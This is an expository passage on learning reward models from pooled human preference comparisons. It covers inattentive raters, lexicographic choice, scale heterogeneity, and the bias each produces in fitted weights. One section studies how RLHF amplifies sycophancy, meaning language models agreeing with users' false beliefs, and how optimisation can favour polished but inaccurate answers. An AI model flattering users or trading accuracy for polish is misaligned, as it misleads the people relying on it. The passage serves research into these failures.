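Whether this contradiction affects a reward model depends on which differences between answers the model can detect. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's excess loss (its loss above that of a perfect predictor of the pooled choices) into two parts. The embedding loss arises because the model's internal features treat different answers as identical. The agreement cost arises because no scores can fit all the comparisons that the features do distinguish.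 The paper proves that as the features become richer, the lower bound on the embedding loss falls and the lower bound on the agreement cost rises.

A reward model that detects only polish has to give the accurate and the plain answer the same score, so it predicts 50% for a pair that raters split 73 to 27. But it can distinguish only two kinds of answer, so there is no loop and hence no contradiction. Its excess loss averages 0.063 per comparison, all of it embedding loss. Adding accuracy to the features eliminates that loss and exposes the loop, but this worsens agreement by less than 0.0005, so the richer features are clearly worth having in this case.

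Dong and colleagues tested this trade-off on synthetic choices and on real data about jokes, sushi and chatbot dialogues. The total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. Their model gave each group of indistinguishable responses its own score, which is simpler than a typical reward model, so the best number of features may differ elsewhere and the trade-off could be less favourable.

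People's choices between AI answers show some evidence of loops. Xing analysed 15,001 votes between 32 models on Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties. Contradictions around loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where Bradley-Terry was correct (p = 0.008). Ignored attributes could cause these loops, but Xing points out that combining different prompts and voters can too.

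After a correction for sampling noise, the misfit in those votes was about 0.0013 bits per comparison. The misfit in the accuracy and polish example is only about half as large, yet the ratio of the weights there falls from 2 to 1.14. A close fit to the choices is therefore poor evidence that the weights are right.

### Two possible targets

So far, the true weight of accuracy has been 2. That is the right target if the 40% of raters who ignore accuracy care about it but are taking a shortcut. If they don't care about it, a developer who wants to represent all raters equally should aim for the average weight, 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2. If a share q of them are taking a shortcut and the rest don't care, the target is 1.2 + 0.8q.

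With polish worth 1, the pooled fit gives a ratio of 1.14. That is far below the target of 2 that applies if the raters were saving effort, but only slightly below the target of 1.2 that applies if they were expressing a preference.

The small error under the preference interpretation also depends on how different the answers are. When the differences are small, the sigmoid is almost a straight line, so averaging probabilities is nearly the same as averaging weights, and the fitted ratio approaches 1.2. The ratio is 1.18 when the differences are half as large as in the example, but only 1.06 when they are twice as large, because the raters who check facts are then nearly unanimous and their choices can't show how much more they care.

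Pooled choices don't even determine the average weight raters put on an attribute. Accurate answers could beat plain ones 72.8% of the time because 60% of raters put a weight of 2 on accuracy and 40% put a weight of 0, for an average of 1.2, or because every rater puts a weight of 0.99 on it. Halpern and colleagues show more generally that populations with different average values can produce identical win rates unless choice probabilities rise linearly with differences in value.

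Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the fitted reward as the utility of a "mythical" user. In this example, the mythical user cares almost equally about accuracy and polish, although every real rater either cares twice as much about accuracy as about polish or ignores accuracy.

One response is to state the target explicitly and stop treating the Bradley-Terry score as the truth. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) does this for leaderboards of language models. It defines a ranking score as any chosen function of the preference probabilities, such as the average win rate, and estimates it without assuming that Bradley-Terry holds. This makes it clearer what a score measures, but the scores are still computed from preference probabilities, which are the same whether raters ignored the facts out of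 haste or indifference.

### What happens when the reward is optimised

A reward model's weights determine how much of one attribute a language model can give up for more of another without lowering its reward. If accuracy and polish are matters of degree, the model can give up to 0.88 units of accuracy for one more unit of polish under the fitted weights. The limit would be 0.5 units under the intended weights and 0.83 under the average weights.

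Suppose that before training, the language model gives a careful answer half of the time and a smoother answer the other half. The smoother answer has one more unit of polish and 0.6 fewer units of accuracy. Its fitted reward is 0.29 higher, so training raises its share to 57% with a KL penalty of τ = 1 and to 95% with τ = 0.1. Under the intended weights, its reward would be 0.2 lower, and training with τ = 0.1 would reduce its share to 12%.

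However, if the raters who ignored accuracy don't care about it, the smoother answer is 0.28 ahead on average, and the fitted reward leads to almost the right policy. The large error here comes entirely from treating these raters' shortcut as a preference.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a similar failure. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief that the user has expressed or implied. Suppose a language model agrees with the user in a share s of its responses to some prompt. Ideal training with a KL penalty then changes that share by

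s(1 − s)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/τ) among responses that agree, m₀ is the same average among responses that correct the user, and Z is the average over all responses. For the careful and the smoother answer, with τ = 0.1, the same formula gives the rise from 50% to 95%.

When optimisation is weak, sycophancy increases if responses that agree with the user have a higher average reward. Strong optimisation gives more weight to the highest scores, so a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even if agreeing responses score lower on average. Picking the highest-reward response out of N has a similar effect as N grows.

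Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the raters using pairs in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, agreeing responses get a higher average reward exactly when the log-odds of raters preferring them average above zero across these pairs. Agreeing responses can win most of the pairs and still get a lower average reward, because a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. If the model is wrong, the average log-odds still predict the direction of the gap, as long as they are far enough from zero compared with the model's errors on those pairs.

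This kind of bias could arise because raters ignore facts. A rater can notice agreement without checking anything. If agreement replaces polish in the example, agreeing responses win most direct comparisons with accurate ones once more than half of the raters ignore accuracy, even though raters who check the facts value accuracy twice as much as agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias could also arise because raters like responses that seem supportive, or because raters share the user's misconception.

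The paper also reports an experiment with public reward models. Each prompt contained a false belief and had 64 generated responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-reward response from a larger sample made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. This is good evidence about the optimisation step, but it doesn't show that raters caused the reward gaps, since a reward model can also generalise badly from sound choices.

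For real differences in taste, Gölz and colleagues bound how much average utility RLHF can lose in the worst case. They let each user's utilities range from 0 to 1 and write β for how sharply choices respond to them. If each user makes only one comparison, then for any training method there are populations in which the best policy has at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

times the average utility of the policy that the method finds. For β = 5 that is a factor of about 2.5. RLHF can do worse, with a factor that grows at least about as fast as β without a KL constraint and exponentially with one. The factor has no upper limit if developers don't draw the two responses in a pair independently. These are results about the least favourable populations, so they don't predict the loss in a typical dataset.

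### When the harm is small

Ignoring an attribute does little damage if the answers that are better on that attribute are also better on the others. If accurate answers are always the polished ones, raters who look only at polish still pick the accurate answer 73% of the time, and raters who check the facts pick it 95% of the time, so the pooled fit ranks the answers correctly. But only the combined value of the two attributes can be estimated from such data, and a fit could attribute all of it to polish. The ranking would then be reliable only while accurate answers are also the polished ones, and optimisation may produce polished answers that are inaccurate if polish is easier to produce than accuracy.

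The harm is also limited when few raters ignore the attribute, but it grows with the attribute's true weight. If 10% of raters ignore accuracy and its true weight is 2, comparisons that differ only in accuracy yield an estimate of 1.68, a reduction of 16%. If the true weight is 4, so that nearly all attentive raters would prefer the more accurate response, the estimate is 2.65, a reduction of 34%.

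Finally, a biased reward can't change a language model's behaviour much if its responses hardly vary in the attribute. In the formula for sycophancy, s(1 − s) is close to zero when a model almost always corrects the user, so moderate optimisation has little sycophancy to amplify. A developer can measure the variation by sampling responses before training. It may differ between prompts. Accuracy is likely to vary most on questions the model finds difficult, and raters may also be least inclined to check the facts on those questions.

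## What happens when people decide on a single attribute?

In the example of accuracy and polish, a rater who ignores accuracy judges only by polish, but still picks the less polished answer 27% of the time. Some survey respondents are much more consistent. In *Lexicographic answering in travel choice*, Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007) asked car drivers in the Norwegian town of Tønsberg to make six choices between trips that differed in parking fee, travel time and distance from the parking place. 38% of the drivers chose the lower fee all six times.

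These drivers may have always taken the cheaper trip as a rule, or they may have weighed everything and found that the other trip never offered enough to justify its fee. Both explanations predict the same six answers.

### Lexicographic choice, dominance and semiorders

In lexicographic choice, a person ranks the attributes by importance and picks the option that is better on the most important one. The next attribute matters only if the options tie, just as the second letter matters in alphabetical order only when the first letters match. Someone who puts accuracy first and politeness second would choose a rude answer with no errors over a polite one with a single error.

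Strict lexicographic choices are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. On the most important attribute where the three options are not all equal, A must be at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C. Since the three aren't all equal, A is strictly better than C on that attribute, so A beats C.

Researchers can't observe the rule a person uses to decide, so they check the person's choices for a dominant attribute, one whose better level the person chooses in all or nearly all tasks. According to *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data*, this was the most common validity test across 55 health datasets.

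A dominant attribute is different from a dominant alternative, which is an option at least as good as the other on every attribute. Choosing a dominant alternative is consistent with every lexicographic rule, so the choice can't show which attribute a person relies on. Bliemer, Rose and Chorus (2017), in *Detecting dominance in stated choice data*, calculated that with three attributes of three levels each, 56% of all possible pairs contain a dominant alternative. Survey designers can leave such pairs out.

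A lexicographic semiorder adds a tolerance for small differences. *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2012) describes the version that the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1969, where the choice depends on the first attribute that differs between the two options by more than a fixed threshold. This tolerance can produce cycles, for example when a rater looks at factual errors first but picks the more readable response if the error counts differ by at most one.

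| Response | Factual errors | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 9 |

When two responses differ by only one error, the rater ignores the difference and picks the one that reads better. The rater therefore picks B over A and C over B. But C has two more errors than A, so the rater picks A over C.

No set of scores can rank the responses this way. If the rater follows the rule 90% of the time and all three pairs are equally common, the Bradley-Terry fit gives the responses identical scores. If the data contain no comparisons of A with C, the fit puts C 4.4 points above A and predicts that C would win 99% of the time, although the rater would choose A in 90% of cases.

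Cycles like this seem to be rare, at least in individual people. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) reported predictable cycles under specially designed conditions. *Transitivity of Preferences*, by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, reconsidered Tversky's data and argued that unambiguous evidence was still lacking. Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices between gambles fitted any lexicographic semiorder. Only three of the 55 health datasets included a test of transitivity, and all three passed, so health surveys provide little evidence either way.

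### Steep trade-offs produce the same answers

A lexicographic rule might let politeness count only when two answers are equally accurate. Over a finite set of options, a weighted sum can produce the same ranking as such a rule. Suppose that three attributes each have levels 0, 1 and 2, and give them weights of 9, 3 and 1. One step on the most important attribute adds 9 points, while the other two attributes together can add at most 8. One step on the middle attribute adds 3 points, and the least important one can add at most 2. The 27 possible options therefore get scores from 0 to 26, in lexicographic order.

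Multiplying all three weights by 5 makes the model agree with the lexicographic chooser 99.3% of the time on even the closest choice. A Bradley-Terry model can therefore imitate a lexicographic chooser as closely as one likes, provided the set of options is finite. If the most important attribute varies continuously, no finite weights are large enough, because even a tiny difference in that attribute has to outweigh all the others.

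This also means that an ordinary trade-off can look like a lexicographic rule. Hess, Rose and Polak (2010) explain why in *Non-trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data*, using choices between a cheaper route and a faster one. If the faster route costs 10 kroner more and saves 15 minutes, it offers time at 40 kroner an hour. Apart from noise, travellers take the faster route if they value an hour at more than 40 kroner and the cheaper one if they value it at less. When someone accepts some offers and declines others, their choices put upper and lower bounds on how much they value an hour. But when someone always takes the cheaper route, we learn only that they value an hour at less than the lowest price offered. They might have taken the faster route at a slightly lower price, or they might have refused it at any price.

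Chance also produces some of these patterns. Someone who picks the cheaper option with 80% probability in each task has a 17% chance of picking it in all of 8 tasks and a 7% chance in all of 12. In *Inconsistent and Lexicographic Choices in Stated Preference Analysis*, Rouwendal and Blaeij (2004) used a logit model to predict how many respondents would appear lexicographic, and found many more in their data. Random noise therefore did not fully explain the patterns, but differences in taste could account for some of the excess.

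Killi and colleagues used three Norwegian travel surveys to study why people answered this way. Within a block of tasks, between 21% and 41% of respondents decided on one attribute throughout. Most attribute levels were within 25% of the respondent's usual trip. Someone with a 20-minute journey would therefore mostly see times between 15 and 25 minutes, which leaves little room for a trade-off.

Before choosing, respondents rated how much the difference between an attribute's best and worst levels mattered to them. In the survey of drivers who encountered congestion, 77% of lexicographic answers came from people who had rated the range of their deciding attribute "very important", compared with 42% among people who traded attributes off. People with higher incomes were more likely to always choose the faster trip, and public transport users with lower incomes were more likely to always choose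 the cheaper one. Lexicographic answers did not become steadily more common as the surveys went on, as they might have if people were getting tired.

Killi and colleagues conclude that most of these respondents had strong preferences and saw too narrow a range of levels, though they can't rule out shortcuts. The ratings and incomes don't separate the two explanations well, because someone who wants to save effort would probably decide on the attribute that matters most to them. Few people kept to the same attribute, which is more informative. In each of the three blocks of the congestion survey, 17% to 22% always chose the faster trip, but only 8.3% did so in all three. Each block combined time and price with a different third attribute, so the rule that many people seemed to follow depended on what that attribute was.

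*Establishing the relevance of non-compensatory choice algorithms from stated choice surveys* reaches a similar conclusion about Dutch travel surveys from 1988 and 1997. Trade-off models, particularly ones that allow for loss aversion, could explain most of the choices, and lexicographic and threshold rules added hardly anything.

### A class for each dominant attribute

In *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics?*, MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues (2025) looked for dominance in a health survey of 201 people. The options had four attributes, three of which had levels with a natural order from worse to better. Each person answered 12 ordinary tasks and two that tested the validity of their answers.

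Thirty-four people failed a validity test, and the researchers asked them about their choices. Between 38% and 42% gave reasons other than ignoring attributes or using a simplifying rule. The numbers are small, and people may not remember or recognise their own shortcuts. Still, the answers support the researchers' advice to treat a "failure" as an unexpected response that needs an explanation.

To separate dominance from ordinary preferences, MacDonald and colleagues fitted a latent class model with four classes. One class has no dominant attribute, and the other three presumably correspond to the three ordered attributes. The model includes constants tied to particular attributes. In simplified form, such a constant rewards an option for having the better level, however small its lead:

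no dominant attribute: log-odds of A over B = Σ_k β_k(x_Ak − x_Bk)

attribute k dominates: log-odds of A over B = α_k z_k

Here z_k is 1 if A has the better level of attribute k, −1 if B does, and 0 if they tie. A large α_k makes the choice almost certain when the options differ on that attribute.

Instead of sorting people with a fixed cut-off, the model gives each person a probability of belonging to each class. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 10% of people belong to a class in which price dominates and choose the cheaper option 90% of the time, while everyone else chooses it 50% of the time. For someone who picks the cheaper option in m of 12 tasks, the odds of belonging to the price class are

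(0.1/0.9) × (0.9/0.5)^m × (0.1/0.5)^(12−m)

The probability is 15% for 9 tasks, 61% for 10 and 99% for 12. But if everyone else cares more about price and chooses the cheaper option 70% of the time, the probability is only 37% even with 11 such choices.

MacDonald and colleagues found that a person had to favour the same attribute in 8 to 10 tasks, depending on the attribute, to have a 50% probability of belonging to its dominance class. They therefore doubt that one rule of thumb can identify dominance for every attribute.

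Two of the ordered attributes also had significantly different weights in the class without dominance than in an ordinary logit fitted to everyone. MacDonald and colleagues see this as a sign of potential bias from shortcuts. But people with strong preferences may also end up in the dominance classes, which would change the weights in the remaining class even if nobody took a shortcut. The remaining class may also have a different scale, so its weights could differ even if its trade-offs were the same.

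### How much do the estimates move?

Hess and colleagues analysed a Danish travel survey in which 2,197 people each made up to eight usable choices between two routes that differed only in time and cost. Almost three times as many people always chose the cheaper route as always chose the faster one. The researchers fitted a simple logit with and without these people.

| People included | Value of an hour saved, in kroner | Change |
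|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 37.92 | |
| All except the 15.9% who always chose the cheaper route | 56.12 | +48% |
| All except the 5.7% who always chose the faster route | 28.32 | −25% |
| Only people who chose each kind at least once | 44.20 | +17% |

These changes are large, but they don't measure bias directly. Removing people who put a low value on time would raise the average even if their answers were sincere, so removing them can itself create bias.

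The direction of the bias can also be hard to predict. Hess and colleagues analysed a survey from South Yorkshire, in which 296 travellers chose between their usual transport and a new tram. A quarter always chose the cheapest option. Leaving them out increased the estimated value of time for car users, as expected, but reduced it for bus users.

Environmental economists have found similar patterns. Campbell, Hutchinson and Scarpa (2006), in *Lexicographic Preferences in Discrete Choice Experiments*, surveyed 600 Irish adults about improvements to the countryside that would cost them between €15 and €80 a year in taxes. Of the 564 who didn't always reject the improvements, 19% said afterwards that they had considered only one attribute. More than half of these people considered only rivers and lakes. They ignored the tax, so their choices don't show how much they would pay for the improvements.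 Campbell and colleagues found that estimates of willingness to pay are biased if the analysis assumes that people who considered only one attribute traded off all of them.

A health study, *Exploring heuristics and assessing their impact in discrete choice experiments* (2026), reanalysed three surveys and estimated that up to 22% of respondents had used particular shortcuts. One analysis added a class of respondents who considered only the risk of side effects. This raised the estimated average willingness to pay for an antibiotic that contributes little to resistance by €15.63 per treatment.

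### Perfectly predictable choices have no best weight

Suppose a rater always picks the longer of two responses, and that the responses in every pair differ only in length, by 100 words. If w is the weight on each 100 words, the average loss is

loss = log(1 + e^(−w))

The loss is 0.31 for a weight of 1, 0.007 for a weight of 5 and 0.00005 for a weight of 10. Its slope, −1/(1 + e^w), is negative for every w, so a larger weight always fits better and no finite weight is best.

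Statisticians call this problem separation. It arises whenever some set of weights puts the chosen option ahead in every pair, because doubling those weights improves the fit. A rater who chooses strictly lexicographically causes it whenever the set of options is finite. The weights 9, 3 and 1 already predict every choice, and 90, 30 and 10 assign those choices higher probabilities.

Software still returns a finite weight because a penalty or the end of training limits its growth. If the developer adds a penalty of (λ/2)w² to the average loss, the fitted weight is 3.4 for λ = 0.01 and 5.2 for λ = 0.001. Without a penalty, gradient descent eventually adds about 2.3 to the weight each time the number of training steps increases tenfold. The fitted weight therefore depends on the developer's settings, and the raters' choices show only that it is large.

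### A minority can turn length into a step

Pooled data usually mix raters like this with others. Suppose that 30% of raters always pick the longer response, while the other 70% follow a logit that gives each extra 100 words a weight of 0.2. If two responses differ only in length, and the difference is d hundred words, then

P(longer response wins) = 0.3 + 0.7 × sigmoid(0.2d)

and the log-odds are

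ln((e^(0.2d) + 0.3) / 0.7)

| Difference in length | Longer response wins | Log-odds | Log-odds per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 65.3% | 0.63 | 6.3 |
| 100 words | 68.5% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 500 words | 81.2% | 1.46 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 words | 91.7% | 2.40 | 0.24 |

With pairs that differ by 100 words, a developer would estimate a weight of 0.78, almost four times the weight that most raters use. The log-odds are 0 when the responses are equally long, but even a tiny difference in length raises them to about 0.62, because all of the 30% of raters who decide on length alone choose the longer response, and so do half of the other 70%. The log-odds then rise slowly as the difference grows.

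No score function can reproduce this step. For example, if three otherwise equally good responses have 100, 101 and 102 words, the longer one wins about 65% of the time in every pair. To match the two neighbouring pairs, the score would have to rise by 0.62 with each extra word. The longest response would then score 1.24 more than the shortest, but its 65% win rate implies a gap of only 0.62. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit puts neighbours 0.42 apart and the longest response 0.83 ahead of the shortest.

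A weight estimated from small differences in length can also mislead when training produces much longer responses. At 0.78 per 100 words, a response that is 500 words longer would score 3.9 points higher, which implies that raters would choose it 98% of the time, but these raters would choose it 81% of the time. A flexible network could fit a curve that flattens at longer lengths, but only if the data include such large differences.

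The minority always chooses the longer response, which limits how often a short response can win, just as raters who never check facts limited how often an accurate answer could win. If the other 70% choose a short, accurate response over a long, inaccurate one 95% of the time, the short response's log-odds among them are 2.9. Across all raters, it wins only 67% of the time, and its log-odds are 0.69. Even if the 70% always chose it, its log-odds would be only 0.85.

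As with accuracy, the right weight depends on why these raters choose as they do. If they are taking a shortcut and would otherwise value length like everyone else, the right weight is 0.2. If they really prefer longer responses, the average weight depends on how strong that preference is, and their choices give only a lower bound on its strength. A rater with a weight of 5 would have a 92% chance of picking the longer response every time in 12 pairs that differ by 100 words. If the whole minority had that weight, the average across all raters would be 1.64, and the fitted weight of 0.78 would be too low.

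Raters don't count words, so the minority who decide on length probably follow something closer to a semiorder. The step would then come at the smallest difference they notice. Below that threshold, they would decide on other attributes, and a slightly longer response would have almost no advantage.

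## What happens when some raters choose more consistently than others?

Two raters can weigh the same attributes in the same proportions and produce very different data. Suppose both think accuracy is worth twice as much as polish, but one is fresh and the other is tired near the end of a long shift. The fresh rater picks an accurate answer over a plain one 88% of the time, and the tired rater does so only 62% of the time. They differ in scale, the factor that multiplies all of a person's weights, even though neither has ignored an attribute or adopted a rule. Economists call such differences scale heterogeneity.

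### Taste multiplied by scale

Scale is the inverse of choice noise. A person with scale μ has noise 1/μ times as large as standard Gumbel noise, so the log-odds are μ times the gap in value. If value is a weighted sum of attributes with tastes β, then

log-odds of A over B = Σ_k (μβ_k)(x_Ak − x_Bk)

A logit coefficient is therefore taste multiplied by scale. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* derives the same result for health surveys.

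Fitting a separate logit model to each rater would give accuracy and polish weights of 2 and 1 for the fresh rater, and 0.5 and 0.25 for the tired one. Both raters have the same tastes, because each gives accuracy twice the weight of polish. A developer who compared only the accuracy weights might wrongly conclude that the tired rater cares a quarter as much about accuracy.

### Testing whether two groups differ in taste or in scale

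Vass, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Scale heterogeneity in healthcare discrete choice experiments*, warn that this problem is especially important when researchers compare subgroups, because an apparent difference in preferences could come from taste, consistency or both. In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a test that tries to separate the two. An analyst who wants to compare, say, experts with crowd workers fits three versions of the logit:

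- a separate set of K weights for each group, with log-likelihoods L₁ and L₂;
- one set of weights for both groups, multiplied by a free scale factor in one of them, with log-likelihood L_scale;
- one set of weights and one scale for both groups, with log-likelihood L_same.

To test whether the groups' tastes differ, the analyst computes 2(L₁ + L₂ − L_scale). If the groups share tastes, this value follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, because the separate fits have 2K parameters and the shared fit has K + 1. If the value is too large, the analyst concludes that tastes differ and stops. Otherwise, the analyst uses 2(L_scale − L_same), which has one degree of freedom, to test whether the scales differ.

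*Taste or Scale?* (2026) demonstrates the test on 500 simulated patients and 500 simulated caregivers, who each made three choices about cancer treatment. The two groups had the same tastes but different scales. The test correctly found no significant difference in taste (statistic 7.9, p > 0.1) and a significant difference in scale (statistic 134, p < 0.001). The study also compared the groups' willingness to pay, a ratio of weights in which scale cancels out. The true ratios were identical, but because of sampling error the estimates differed by about $8,000 per extra month of life (p = 0.054).

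The test can also miss a real difference in taste. In *Discrete choice models*, Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016) simulated two groups of 5,000 people who each chose once among three options with four attributes. One group cared about all four attributes, while the other chose less consistently and gave two of them no weight. The taste statistic was 0.02 (p = 0.9995), so the test did not detect the difference.

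The shared fit gave the noisier group a scale 0.32 times that of the other group. This implied weights of about 0.04 in magnitude on the two attributes that the noisier group ignored, and the group's choices were too random to distinguish 0.04 from zero. The scale factor had therefore absorbed the effect of ignoring those attributes, known as attribute non-attendance. The same could easily happen with hurried raters, who are likely both to choose more randomly and to skip attributes.

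### Scale in health surveys

Few health researchers have tested for differences in scale. In *Accounting for Scale Heterogeneity in Healthcare-Related Discrete Choice Experiments*, Wright, Vass and colleagues (2018) found 626 choice experiments published between 1990 and early 2016, of which 278 compared groups. Only 49 of those discussed scale, and 20 formally accounted for it. Four used the Swait-Louviere test. Scale differed in 13 of the 20 studies that tested for it (65%). Researchers may have been more likely to test when they already suspected a difference, so the rate among all 278 could be lower.

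In *Scale and rate heterogeneity in the EQ-5D-5L valuation*, Jumamyradov, Craig and Jakubczyk (2024) estimated how much scale varies between individuals. The EQ-5D-5L describes health on five dimensions, such as mobility and pain, with five levels each. American adults chose between pairs of health descriptions that could also differ in how long the person would live. The researchers explored their models on 1,017 people and repeated the analysis on another 1,229.

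In the second sample, the logarithm of scale had a standard deviation of 0.998. Someone one standard deviation above the middle therefore had 7.4 times the scale of someone one standard deviation below. If the less consistent person picks the better option 60% of the time, the more consistent one picks it 95% of the time. (In the first sample, the ratio was 4.8.)

Allowing for these differences, and for differences in how much people discount later years, raised the estimated value of a year in the worst health state from −0.545 to −0.191, where 0 is as bad as being dead. The estimated effects of individual health problems were generally smaller but followed a similar pattern, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two models. The change can't be attributed to scale alone, because the model also let discounting vary. It used the same weights for health problems for everyone, so some of the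 apparent differences in scale may be differences in how much each problem matters to different people.

People who discounted later years more heavily also had higher scales, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.91 in the two samples. Jumamyradov and colleagues caution that their method can estimate correlations poorly. If the result is right, though, people who choose more consistently can also tend to share a particular preference, which matters when data are pooled.

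Including scale may also improve predictions. *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?* (2019) concluded that choice experiments can predict choices that mimic real decisions if the model accounts for differences in both scale and taste.

### An arbitrary unit can change the conclusions

In a model with several scales, the analyst must choose a reference group and set its scale to 1. The choice is arbitrary and doesn't affect the model's predictions, but it changes the reported weights and can change which weights are statistically significant.

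Davis and colleagues show this with a survey of 52 people in Chilean fishing organisations, who picked the most and least important reasons for not monitoring their fishing areas. The model put 25% of them in a consistent group and 75% in an erratic one, and also let the scale differ between picks of the most and least important reason. Three reasons differed significantly from the baseline reason when the consistent group's "most important" picks were the reference, but none did when the reference was the erratic group's "least important" picks. Both sets of results came from the same model with the same log-likelihood. A reader who saw only the first set might think the fishers broadly agreed on a ranking, although three-quarters of them showed little more than a dislike of one reason.

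Changing the reference can change a weight's significance because each group's weight is the product of two uncertain estimates, the reference weight and the scale factor. In one simulated example, changing the reference reduced the strongest weight's z-statistic from 7.7 to 1.8. If the scale factor were known exactly, the z-statistics would stay the same. Davis and colleagues recommend reporting the weights for every group. The published version of their paper, *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, gives examples of studies with this problem.

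The reference group also sets the unit of the reward. In the simulation with two groups of 5,000, switching the reference from the noisier group to the more consistent one would multiply every score by 3.16. In training with a KL penalty, this would have the same effect as dividing τ by 3.16.

### Shared tastes preserve the order but not the spacing

The simplest case for a pooled reward model is one in which all raters have the same tastes and their scales are unrelated to which pairs they see. If a share π_c of raters has scale μ_c, and A is better than B by d, then

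P(A over B) = Σ_c π_c × sigmoid(μ_c d)

Every term is 50% when d = 0 and rises with d, so the better response always wins more than half the time. But the log-odds don't rise in proportion to d. The table shows what happens if half the raters have a scale of 3 and half have a scale of 0.2.

| True gap | Consistent raters pick the better response | Erratic raters pick it | All raters | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
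| 0.5 | 81.8% | 52.5% | 67.1% | 0.71 |
| 1 | 95.3% | 55.0% | 75.1% | 1.11 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 59.9% | 79.8% | 1.37 |
| 4 | 100.0% | 69.0% | 84.5% | 1.70 |

Doubling the gap from 1 to 2 adds only 0.27 to the log-odds, so a serious error looks only slightly worse than a moderate one. This happens because the consistent raters already agree almost unanimously at a gap of 1, and any further increase has to come from the erratic ones.

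This matters when a developer averages scores. Suppose one language model beats a baseline by 1 on every prompt, while another beats it by 4 on half of the prompts and ties on the rest. The first model's average lead is 1 and the second's is 2. But if raters compare each answer with the baseline, the fitted averages put the first model ahead, at 1.11 to 0.85.

The fitted scores keep the right order if raters see all pairs of responses equally often. The fit then ranks responses by their average win rate, and a better response has a higher win rate against every opponent. If raters see some pairs more often than others, the order can be wrong. Suppose four responses have true values A = 2.5, B = 2, C = 1 and D = 0, and raters compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. The fit puts A above D by 1.46 in log-odds. It puts B above D by 2.21, because it adds B's advantage over C to C's advantage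 over D, and each is a gap of 1 in true value that gives log-odds of about 1.11. The model therefore ranks B above A, although raters would pick A over B 67% of the time.

### When the ratios of weights survive

The link is the curve that turns a score into a probability. Pooling raters with different scales produces a curve that isn't logistic, so a logit model fitted to their choices has the wrong link. According to *Statistical inference for counting processes under shape heterogeneity* (2023), a wrong link generally biases the estimates, but their relative sizes can still be correct if the explanatory variables have an elliptically symmetric distribution, such as the multivariate normal. *Variable Screenings in Binary Response Regressions with Multivariate Normal Predictors* (2014) derives a version of this result for yes-or-no outcomes, in which the fitted weights converge to a multiple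 of the true ones, and credits the same conclusion to Li and Duan (1989).

To prove this, let x be the differences in attributes between two responses, and suppose that choices depend on x only through the true score gap β·x. Under elliptical symmetry, for any other weights w, the average of w·x among pairs with the same true gap is c(β·x), where c is a constant. The logistic loss is convex, so replacing w·x with this average can't increase the expected loss. The weights cβ therefore fit at least as well as w, and the best fit has the same ratios as β.

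AI responses probably don't meet this condition. An answer may be either correct or incorrect, and a few responses may be much longer than the rest. Suppose accuracy is worth 2 and polish 1, and raters have the scales in the table. If every pair differs in only one of the two attributes, the fitted weights are 1.37 for accuracy and 1.11 for polish, a ratio of 1.24 instead of 2. Adding an equal number of comparisons between accurate and polished answers restores the ratio of 2, but only because the values of accurate, polished and plain answers happen to be evenly spaced.

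The result also requires everyone to have the same tastes, so it offers no protection when some raters ignore accuracy.

### Consistent raters count for more

If scale is related to taste, pooling can favour one side of a disagreement. Suppose two equally large groups disagree about which of two responses is better, and each prefers its favourite by a gap of 1. One group has a scale of 3 and picks its favourite 95.3% of the time, while the other has a scale of 0.5 and picks its favourite 62.2% of the time. The more consistent group's favourite then gets 66.5% of all picks.

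Optimisation can widen this lead. If a language model initially gives each response half of the time, training on the fitted gap of 0.69 with τ = 0.1 makes it give the consistent group's favourite 99.9% of the time. That favourite wins most of the raters' picks even if the consistent group is a minority, as long as the group makes up more than about 21% of raters.

When gaps are small, the sigmoid is almost a straight line, and the pooled log-odds are approximately

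Σ_c π_c μ_c d_c

where d_c is the gap as group c sees it. Each rater's influence is then proportional to their scale, so a consistent rater in this example counts as much as six erratic ones. When gaps are large, even erratic raters choose predictably and the difference in influence shrinks. With a gap of 5, the consistent group's favourite wins only 53.8% of the picks.

With more than two options, the fitted model may favor a compromise option. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023), Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues simulated one person who likes iced coffee and another who likes hot coffee, without recording who made each choice. A model fitted as if one person had made every choice learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither wanted. In a similar experiment with text, one simulated rater preferred short sentences and the other long ones,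 and the trained language model wrote many medium-length ones.

When two people disagree, the fitted reward can move towards the preference of the one who chooses more consistently, and so has the larger scale. Suppose one person likes coffee best at 5°C and the other at 65°C, value falls with the squared distance from the favourite temperature, and the differences in value are small enough for the approximation to hold. If their scales are equal, the fitted reward peaks at 35°C. If the person who prefers 5°C has a scale of 3 and the other has a scale of 0.5, it peaks at about 14°C.

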